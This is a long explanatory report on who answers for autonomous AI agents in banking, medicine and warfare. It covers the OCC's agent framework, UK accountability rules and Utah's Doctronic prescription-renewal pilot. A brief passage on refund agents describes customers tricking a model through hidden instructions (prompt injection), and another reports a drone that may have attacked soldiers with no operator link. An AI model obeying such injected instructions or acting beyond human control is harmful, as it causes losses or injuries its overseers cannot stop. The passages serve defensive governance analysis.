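# Trust and accountability of autonomous AI agents in finance, healthcare and national security

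## What autonomous agents are and what it means to hold someone accountable for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or equipment. Unlike a chatbot that only explains how to dispute a card charge, an agent can log in, file the dispute and follow up for a reply. Agents can now move money, renew prescriptions and help find military targets, sometimes without a person approving each action. When an agent's mistake harms someone, it is often unclear who should answer for it.

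### Agents and degrees of autonomy

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish an agent from the language model inside it by what the agent can do. The user sets a goal, and the agent works out how to reach it and revises its approach as new information comes in. In the paper's terms, the human keeps "goal autonomy" and the agent has "solution autonomy". The agent can use software tools, recruit other AI systems as assistants, and act directly on outside systems, which may include making payments. Most of the problems come from solution autonomy, because people know what they asked for but cannot fully predict how the agent will do it.

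In everyday usage, "agentic" has a looser meaning. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in US health care between August and December 2025 and found no shared definition. Engineers associated the word with planning, memory and tool use. Clinicians tended to mean software that carries out a workflow with fixed steps, and some interviewees would not apply the word to current medical products.

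Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person approving each step. It is separate from ability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while an agent with a browser, a code editor and a company credit card may ask for approval before every action. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) draw this contrast in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and conclude that autonomy is a setting developers choose. They define five levels by what remains for the user to do. At Level 1 the user is an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At Level 2 the user and agent share the work, and the user can take over at any moment. At Level 3 the agent leads and consults the user about preferences. At Level 4 the agent returns to the user only when it is stuck or when a consequential action needs approval. At Level 5 the user can only read the activity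 log and press an emergency off-switch.

Regulators and armed forces more often use two older phrases. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means that a person monitors the agent and can intervene, but does not approve each action.

If an agent that pays a household's bills prepares each payment and waits for the account holder to confirm it, the holder is in the loop. If the agent pays bills under a set amount by itself, while the holder can watch and halt it, and asks for confirmation only on larger ones, the holder is on the loop for small bills and in the loop for large ones. If the agent needs no confirmation at all and the holder has only a log and an off-switch, the agent has reached Level 5, even though the model that runs it hasn't changed.

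In health care, the technology company Doctronic is piloting an AI system for routine prescription renewals under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. According to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and physicians review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. The pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covered the results that appeared in May 2026. A doctor who reviews a renewal after it has taken effect is no longer in the loop, and is not really on the loop either, because the act is already done. The case also shows a limit of the five-level scale, which is based only on what the user does. Here the user is the patient, and someone else approves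 the renewal.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a hypothetical drone that searches for a terror suspect by itself, then waits for a soldier's order to fire. The soldier is in the loop but relies on what the drone has found. The chapter also cites a UN expert panel on Libya, which reported in 2021 that a drone of the Kargu-2 type may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers with no data link to its operator. If so, nobody was on the loop, meaning that nobody was supervising the drone and able to stop it.

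Cases like the Libyan one are still the exception. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and autonomy scales, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues described current clinical systems as "0% autonomous".

### The chain of parties

Between the people who train a model and the person who feels the effects of its actions there are usually several organisations.

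| Party | Payment agent | Prescription-renewal agent | Target-selection system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Company that trained the language model | Company that trained the language model | Company or state laboratory that trained the recognition model |
| Agent vendor | Firm that built the payment software around the model | Doctronic, in the Utah pilot | Weapons manufacturer |
| Deployer | Bank | Clinic or telehealth service (in Utah, Doctronic again) | Armed force |
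| Supervising professional | Operations or compliance officer | Reviewing physician | Officer in charge of the system |
| User | Account holder | Patient who asks for the renewal | Commander who sets the task |
| Person affected | Account holder, or whoever should have received the money | Patient | Anyone in the area of a strike |

The model developer and the agent vendor are both developers in the broad sense, since each builds part of the agent. One organisation can also hold several roles. Doctronic built the Utah system, runs it, and supplied the physicians whose reviews produced the first results. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state's Office of AI Policy has begun an independent review, and Doctronic's multiple roles are presumably one reason for it.

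Sources differ on what "deployer" means. The EU's AI Act, which the table follows, applies it to the organisation that uses the system. Reed and colleagues apply it to the intermediary firm that adapts a model for a particular purpose.

### Answering, blame and liability

Suppose a bank's payment agent sends a tenant's rent to a stranger because of a fault that an engineer at the vendor had seen in testing and kept quiet about. Most people would blame the engineer. But the bank's contract obliges it to refund the tenant, and its head of payments, who had never heard of the fault, must explain to the regulator how the agent came to be in use.

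The bank in this story is liable, meaning it has a legal duty to compensate for harm or face a penalty. The head of payments is accountable, meaning they must explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The engineer is morally responsible, meaning they are a fair target for blame. The head of payments may share some of that moral responsibility if the job included asking about known faults. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that ignorance is no excuse where a person's role includes a duty to know. Courts have their own tests for liability, which need not depend on blame.

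Accountability is the hardest of these ideas to define. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, mention a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. The most useful one here comes from Bovens, who was writing about the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation. These need not follow, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

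For any agent, one can ask who answers for it, to whom, for what, by what standard, and with what consequence. In Utah, Doctronic answers for the renewals to the state office that approved the pilot. Each month it must report how many requests came in, how many the system accepted or denied, and what the supervising physician decided. The standard, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), is that the safeguards should replicate the standard of care. The consequence is presumably the loss of a temporary permission.

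Bovens would not count the monthly report alone as accountability, because he regards openness as only a precondition. A specific person or body must also read the figures, press for explanations and be able to act on the answers. There may also be too many people or bodies in this role, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A physician who approves a bad renewal could face a court, a professional tribunal and a state inspector, each asking for different information and judging it differently.

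One purpose of the accountability process is to repair what went wrong. Cranefield and Oren list its outcomes as correcting the error, punishing those at fault, compensating the victim and changing the system so that the failure does not recur. They also propose that software agents could take part in the process, and sketch an example in which rescue robots explain a late delivery to a human operator, who then revises the rule that caused it. An agent that can do this would be a useful witness, but it could hardly replace the accountable party as long as praise, punishment and disgrace have no effect on it.

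### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

Blame normally requires both knowledge and control. The person must have known, or been in a position to know, what could happen, and must have been able to do something about it. Reed and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, also make knowledge and control a condition of coherent accountability. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains that the operating manual connects knowledge and control for an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, so the operator can use it predictably and takes on responsibility along with control. For example, if a properly used candle burns the house down, whoever lit it is at fault, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

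When work is delegated to an agent, the people who understand its risks can be different from those who control its use. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not where people will use it. The vendor that adapts it is often smaller and less expert, yet makes choices much closer to the eventual harm. A bank or hospital understands its own setting but may never learn of weaknesses that others found earlier, either because of commercial secrecy or because the danger appears only when all the parts run together. The result, according to interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, is that developers describe their systems as mere tools, deployers point to the vendor's marketing, and the clinician carries the legal risk.

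Matthias called the extreme case a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person seems to have had both the knowledge and the control needed to be fairly blamed. One of his examples is a Mars rover that learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer wrote a sound learning method, but the rover acted on images it had gathered after landing. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

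His argument assumes machines that rewrite their own rules while in use. Most of today's agents do not retrain themselves during use, so the argument does not apply to them unchanged. But they are still unpredictable, because an agent free to choose its means can do things nobody listed in advance, and its behaviour can drift as interactions accumulate.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers a good reply to Matthias, arguing that loss of control does not by itself create a responsibility gap. It uses the case of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the crash, but most people would still hold him responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. The paper argues that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon and an owner who sets off in a self-driving car likewise accept foreseeable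 kinds of accident. A gap remains possible only where another condition for responsibility fails, above all where nobody could have foreseen the consequence.

The disagreement is then about what counts as foreseeing an error. It is easy to predict that an agent might pay the wrong person, but the exact steps that lead to it may not be predictable, and a user who is told only that errors can happen has little information to act on. It seems fair to blame a bank for ignoring the general risk, but much less fair to blame one clerk for missing the particular error. There is a longer dispute about whether the reply also holds for killing in war.

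A gap is also easy to confuse with what Bovens and others call the problem of many hands. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, someone had left the doors open, someone had failed to check them, and the ship itself was unstable. Many people were to blame, and it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved. Many failures of AI agents will probably resemble the ferry more than the rover. Better records can help in cases like the ferry, where the facts exist and somebody has to find them, but they cannot identify a culprit if nobody is to blame.

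Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does can defeat the purpose of using it. Matthias considered this requirement for a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and observed that a place with an expert to check every result would not need the program. Utah's pilot faces a milder form of the same problem, since each renewal that a doctor must read still leaves the doctor with some of the work.

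### The moral crumple zone

Even when nobody meets the conditions for blame, people may blame somebody, usually the nearest human operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, and the technology appears sound.

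In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the driver. Federal investigators then reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's factory-fitted safety features were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver was partly to blame for looking down shortly before the impact. But the job was to watch a machine that nearly always worked and take over instantly when it failed, and decades of research have found that people do this badly.

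Rules can make a human operator take the blame for a system's failure, a role Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to confused pilots. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failure in the handover itself can only be classed as pilot error. A physician who signs off a long run of renewals or a soldier who confirms a drone's find could end up in much the same position.

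This does not always happen. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had been given. Blame went to the manufacturer, partly because the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiry had established the software fault. Elish studied a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which show that the pattern exists but give little indication of how common it is.

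### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude people take towards a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. A physician in the study by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues observed that a designer can make users trust a product that "doesn't necessarily deserve the trust". Trust is warranted when people rely on a system only as much as its dependability for the task justifies. People can trust a system too much or too little. A reviewer may approve bad prescription renewals without checking them because the last hundred were fine, or a clinic may refuse a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. A good record on renewals is also weak evidence that a system can be relied on for a different task, such as starting a patient on a new drug.

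Clinicians' trust also depends on more than a tool's dependability. Another interviewee said that surgeons may not trust a tool because "they are on the hook" for the outcome. Clearer rules about who is accountable could change how much people rely on an agent without improving the agent, so increased use is poor evidence that trust is warranted.

### The order of the work

Much of the work of accountability comes before anything goes wrong. A bank limits what its agent may spend or trade, a medical regulator decides which treatment decisions an agent may make, and an armed force decides who may authorise a system and for what use. Once the agent is running, people have to review its acts in a way that catches errors. Outsiders need proof of which agent acted and who authorised it, a record that lets them reconstruct what it did, and enough disclosure, independent checking and incident reporting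 that they don't have to rely on the deployer's word. With that evidence, courts and regulators can divide liability among developer, deployer and user, and decide who answers when a customer loses money, a patient is harmed or a state's system injures someone it should not have.

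## Setting limits on an agent's authority in a bank or investment firm

Before a bank or investment firm lets an agent move money, it has to decide what the agent may do, how much harm a mistake could cause, and who can stop it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a detailed guide to these decisions, *Super Intelligence*, on 4 November 2026 (Bulletin 2026-54). The OCC wrote this framework for its examiners, who inspect banks, and it does not bind the banks themselves.

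The OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, a term it took from an executive order that autumn. The term does not mean AI beyond human ability. The OCC notes that SI helped prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

### The gap in the April guidance

US banks have had joint federal guidance on "model risk" since 2011. Model risk is the danger of relying on a statistical model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose, such as a credit score that misjudges a new kind of borrower. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a revised version (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks.

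The revised guidance covers how a bank should develop, validate and monitor its models, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also defines a model narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Software that only follows fixed rules, with no such theory behind it, does not count. A payment agent could therefore fall outside the guidance either because a language model runs it or because it is too simple to count as a model, even though both kinds of agent could send a customer's money to the wrong account.

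*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion article on the new guidance, asked whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". The agencies had promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of agentic AI, but others wanted faster action. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

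The umbrella group for state bank regulators had already published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The OCC's November framework fills the gap for national banks, which are fewer but include the country's largest. The April principles still apply to older kinds of model.

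### Consequences before sophistication

The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Purpose covers what the agent may do, and risk covers the consequences if it does this badly. Control covers ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions. Oversight covers who monitors the agent and who is accountable for its use. Resilience is the bank's ability to contain a failure and recover from it while continuing to operate, and assurance is the evidence that the controls still work. Some components belong to two pillars, such as human review, which is both a control and a form of oversight.

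All six share one principle: the more harm an agent could do through failure or misuse, the tighter its controls could be, with less autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent checking. A bank may grade an agent by its potential consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (how far the bank has handed over the power to act) and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Someone still has to read a draft and act on it before a mistake in it has any effect, while the simpler agent can initiate a mistaken transaction itself.

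Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012 involved no AI agent, but it shows the risk of letting even simple software trade with a firm's money without human approval. In late July the US brokerage began installing new code in the software that routed its customers' orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, old code on that server began sending unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

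The framework also gives an example method for sorting agents into risk tiers, with sample definitions of the tiers. Because these are only examples, a bank can define its own tiers, and two banks may put similar agents in different ones.

### From permitted acts to an off-switch

The components form a procedure when read in order. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, goes through them for banks.

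The bank starts by writing down what the agent is for and what it must not do. The record may also cover which people or systems can use the agent, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person should review its work or suspend the agent. For an agent that handles refunds, the bank might allow it to refund fees and card purchases to the account that paid, but forbid it to change a customer's address or pay anyone else. The bank would revisit the record after any material change.

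A written limit also needs something to enforce it. If a bank tells a language model never to refund more than $200, the model will usually comply, but it may misread a case, or a customer may trick it with instructions hidden in a message (prompt injection). If the bank's payment system itself rejects any larger refund from the agent, the limit holds whatever the model does. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may treat the agent's permissions and tools as part of its "attack surface", the openings available to an attacker. Denying the agent access to the wire system, for example, prevents it from sending a fraudulent wire even if someone misleads it.

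Next the bank grades the risk. The factors could include:

- how consequential the agent's decisions are, and whether the bank can reverse them
- the effect on customers and on the bank's finances
- how autonomous the agent is, and how wide its permissions are
- how sensitive its data is, and where the model and data came from
- how well the bank can explain its results
- which other systems depend on it, or it on them.

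A bank needs to weigh these factors together, because a large payment that it can reverse the same day may do less damage than a small leak of private data, which it can never take back.

The grade then guides the choice of controls, above all whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. Under the framework, a person on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee who sees a payment three seconds after it has left the bank has little of either. Nobody can give much thought to each of 5,000 daily approvals, and human reviewers have weaknesses even at lower volumes. Privacy and consumer law still apply in full, including to new data the agent creates, such as its logs.

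Someone also has to be responsible for the agent. The board and senior management may identify an accountable executive and an owner for each use, keep a complete inventory of agents, and decide who can approve or refuse an agent at important stages of its lifecycle. The inventory matters because a bank can hardly assign responsibility for an agent it doesn't know it is running. The board may also set an "SI risk appetite", the amount of SI risk it is willing to take. The OCC does not require one, because it treats SI as adding to existing risks, such as credit and operational risk, rather than as a separate risk category.

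An agent is harder to test than a credit score because the same request can lead to different actions on different days, and an outside supplier may keep updating the model. A bank would want to run each test case many times and repeat the tests after an update. Even if an agent handles 1,000 independent test refunds without an error, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 0.3%. At 500 refunds a day, that could still mean one or two wrong refunds daily. The estimate also assumes that real customers behave like the test cases, and fraudsters will try to behave differently.

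Once the agent is running, the bank monitors average performance and watches for rare events that could cause serious harm. An alert is useful only if somebody has the job of acting on it. Before the market opened on the morning of Knight's failure, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the order router, but nobody acted on them.

Finally, the bank plans how to stop the agent and recover. For more consequential or autonomous uses, Morrison Foerster describes a documented and tested plan for detection, containment, suspension, fallback arrangements and putting things right for customers. After the agent is switched off, payments already in the queue may still go out, and customers will still want refunds. Knight had no adequate procedures for such an incident, and its staff first removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the losses worse.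 The plan may also cover outside agents that customers send through the bank's channels, though some banks block such agents.

### Three agents at one bank

Suppose a bank wants to use three agents: a drafting assistant for its customer service staff, a refund agent with a limit of $200 per refund, and an agent that can wire up to $50,000. If the bank sorts its agents into three grades, the OCC's factors could lead to something like this:

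| | Drafting assistant | Refund agent | Wire agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one error | A misleading reply, if staff miss the mistake | Up to $200 lost, or an unfair refusal | Up to $50,000 lost |
| Reversibility | Easy until staff send the reply | Usually possible with a correcting entry | Difficult once the money arrives |
| Autonomy | Cannot act outside the bank | Acts alone below the limit | Could empty an account if left alone |
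| Permissions | Reads customer messages | Reads transactions and credits accounts | Reads invoices and debits accounts |
| Grade | Low | Medium | High |
| Human role | Staff edit and send every reply | A supervisor monitors and can halt refunds | A second person approves every wire |
| Other controls | No access to unrelated customer files | Daily total, limit per customer, refunds only to the account that paid | List of approved payees, daily total, separate check on new payees |
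| Testing | Sample of drafts for accuracy | Past disputes and attempts at fraud | Independent tests, including forged invoices |
| Suspension | Staff write replies themselves | Automatic halt at the daily total, then manual refunds | Immediate loss of access, freeze on queued wires, calls to receiving banks |

The refund agent shows why a limit on each transaction isn't enough. At 500 refunds a day, a fault that paid the maximum every time would cost $100,000, twice the wire agent's largest single payment. People who discover a trick that works on the agent will repeat it and tell others. With a daily limit of $10,000, the payment system would stop the agent after 50 maximum refunds. This limit might interrupt service on a busy day, so the bank has to decide how much inconvenience to accept in exchange for a smaller possible loss.

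The wire agent could similarly pay a false invoice for $120,000 in three parts, each below its limit, so the bank needs to cap the total and look for related payments. The safest arrangement is to let the agent prepare wires without giving it the technical means to release them. A person with separate credentials then checks the payee and sends the wire. The bank also needs to know which agent prepared the wire and on whose authority. If the agent performs well for a year, the bank might let it pay regular suppliers small amounts by itself and still require individual approval for everything else.

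The drafting assistant could be the most advanced of the three and still need the lightest controls, because its grade depends on how the bank uses it. If someone connects it to the email system so that it sends replies itself, the bank should grade it again because its permissions have changed. The bank should also regrade it if staff start using it to explain loan refusals. US law requires lenders to give applicants accurate reasons for a refusal, so a poor draft could put the bank in breach even though no money has moved.

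### Named managers in Britain

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A firm and its named senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if the firm bought the system from another company. Technology providers may also need FCA authorisation, which UK law already requires for activities such as arranging investments or initiating payments for customers. This requirement can apply to a company whose own agent does these things for the public, but not necessarily to one that only sells software to a bank.

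The duty on individuals comes from the Senior Managers regime. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold executives to account for failures that involved several departments. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A person needs regulators' approval before taking up a senior management role, such as chief executive or head of operations. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing what they are accountable for.

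If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager responsible for that part of the business or ban them from the industry. The regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

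In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform run by another company in its parent group, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 under the regime for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the supplier properly. A manager who buys an agent would presumably have to do much the same work, such as examining the vendor's evidence and making sure that the bank can stop the agent.

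This is much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than an owner's name in a bank's inventory, because the manager answers to an outside body that can ask questions and impose penalties. But a statement of responsibilities doesn't give the manager any more knowledge of how the vendor's model fails. If vendors keep that information to themselves, a senior manager could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for a system that others built. The manager can still refuse to buy the agent or restrict what it does, which is a stronger position than that of a pilot who suddenly receives control from an autopilot.

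What counts as reasonable steps for an agent is still unsettled. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, gives examples of good and poor practice from supervision, industry and the regulator's AI Lab, where firms can test their systems. Managers can compare their own practice with these examples, but the examples do not guarantee that a regulator will later approve of a particular decision.

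### Singapore's wider framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a voluntary framework for agents in any industry. It recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks for an agent and limit its tools and data in advance. It also recommends making people meaningfully accountable by setting points at which a human must approve the agent's actions, using technical controls throughout the agent's life, and helping users act responsibly.

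Much of this resembles the OCC's procedure, but the attention to users is a useful addition. A customer who does not know that an agent can make a payment, or how to cancel one, cannot supervise the agent. Banks in Singapore also answer to a separate financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents in November 2025.

### Guidance or binding rules

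The OCC's framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under a general rule on supervisory guidance, OCC examiners will not formally criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the agency will not bring an enforcement action on that basis. Examiners may still mention guidance as an example of sound practice. If an agent made thousands of wrong payments, the OCC could act against the bank for unsafe conduct or for breaking a consumer protection law, but not just for skipping the risk grading.

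There are good reasons not to make the framework binding. Agents change quickly, and the OCC plans to update the framework regularly, which is much easier with guidance than with a formal rule. A small community bank with one customer service agent also does not need the same controls as a bank with hundreds of agents. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure that banks' systems operate safely. Banks still have a practical reason to follow the framework. Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework gives an insight into what examiners may consider.

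However, informal pressure works best on banks that are already careful. A bank in a hurry to launch an agent can put off the inventory and the recovery plan, and its customers may learn of this only after something goes wrong. Flexible guidance can also frustrate a cautious bank, which cannot tell when it has done enough. The framework is only a month old, so it is too soon to tell how much it changes what banks do.

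Experience with automated trading suggests that a binding rule can help regulators hold a firm accountable even when it doesn't prevent a failure. Since 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers with access to the stock market to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The rule was already in force when Knight failed. The Commission used it to identify specific controls that Knight should have had, and fined the firm $12 million in 2013 for lacking them.

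A regulator could require every agent that moves customers' money to have a named owner, a limit enforced outside the model, and a tested way to stop it. These requirements depend little on how the agent works, so they should remain suitable as the technology changes. The number of test cases and the frequency of human checks are better left to guidance, because what suits a refund agent today may be wrong for one that sends wire transfers, or for the same refund agent next year.

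## Approving an agent to make medical decisions

A bank can largely decide for itself how much authority to give an agent, but a medical company has less freedom because US states let only licensed professionals prescribe medicines, and software cannot hold a licence. Before an agent can make medical decisions alone, a government usually has to suspend a rule or authorise the software as a medical device. Utah suspended some of its rules for Doctronic, whose agent began handling prescription renewals in January 2026. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, used its device rules to authorise software that detects an eye disease without a doctor reading the images.

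### Utah's regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a government relaxes particular rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024 and put the new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in charge. A company submits a plan for deployment and safety, and the Office negotiates an agreement with the company and the agency that normally enforces the rules.

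The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite its title, all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals, which would otherwise count as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed some telehealth rules and will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. A renewal can therefore carry the name of a clinician who never dealt with the patient, although Doctronic must tell the pharmacist that the renewal came from an AI system.

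This protection covers only renewals, and only while Doctronic follows the agreement. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and injured patients keep their right to sue. The Office can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

The agreement also states that it is not an endorsement or approval of Doctronic's AI. The state had decided only that the agent was safe enough to test under supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), could easily have given patients a different impression, because it introduced Doctronic as "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills".

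### How the agent handles a renewal

The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The agent matches the name to the patient's and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent prescription. If a doctor has since changed the dose, the agent passes the case to a physician.

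Otherwise, the agent asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it works, and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses, new allergies or overdue blood tests. It also checks for interactions with the patient's other medicines. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, the agent can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for one at any point. The agent is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

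The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote in a policy memorandum in May that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list itself seems to conflict with this, because it includes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and metformin for diabetes, and doctors usually order regular blood tests for patients on either.

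The memorandum dealt mainly with the related problem that the agent doesn't normally see the patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not that their kidneys have since begun to fail or that a hospital told them to stop taking it. The Office pointed out that doctors' practices often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records. But it conceded that this was not a complete defence. Missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

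The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the record or arrange a video visit before any renewal. It decided against this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the requirement might shut out the people who most need another way to renew. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic offer patients both options and note why they decline.

### Three phases of review

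Physicians check renewals before issue for the first 250 patients (Phase One) and after issue for the next 1,000 (Phase Two). In Phase Three, under the agreement, they review only 5–10% of renewals each month. Some press accounts instead gave the first threshold as 250 decisions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a review of a 10% sample.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. In April, the state replied to critics that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase. It did not give a numerical threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what result would keep the agent in the first phase.

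### The first five months

In May, Utah published a data sheet covering the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the remaining 9%. Physicians thought 31% of the cases the AI passed to them had not needed to be passed on.

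Some reports gave the agreement rate as 97%, which also comes from the data sheet but measures something different. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one looked at the case, and in 97% of recommended renewals at least one of the two was satisfied.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would accept about 655 of them, the second would accept roughly 43 of the rest, and neither would accept the remaining 22 or so. Because the second physician saw only disputed cases, the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician reviewing the 655 would probably have questioned some of them. The 91% figure is therefore the fairer measure of how often one physician agrees with the agent.

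In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah added that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, much of the 9% may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. But the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, both doctors could wrongly approve the renewal.

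The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The press accounts give percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 100 recommended renewals, for example, the margin of error around the 91% would run from about 84% to 95%.

About three months in, the Utah Department of Commerce had received no reports of serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". However, outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The Department did not yet have robust evidence of benefits but plans to measure them in the later phases.

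The pilot was still in Phase One after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's latest report, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's 12-month term began at signing rather than at launch, so it ended in October 2026 unless the Office granted the one extension allowed, of up to a year.

### The licensing board's objections

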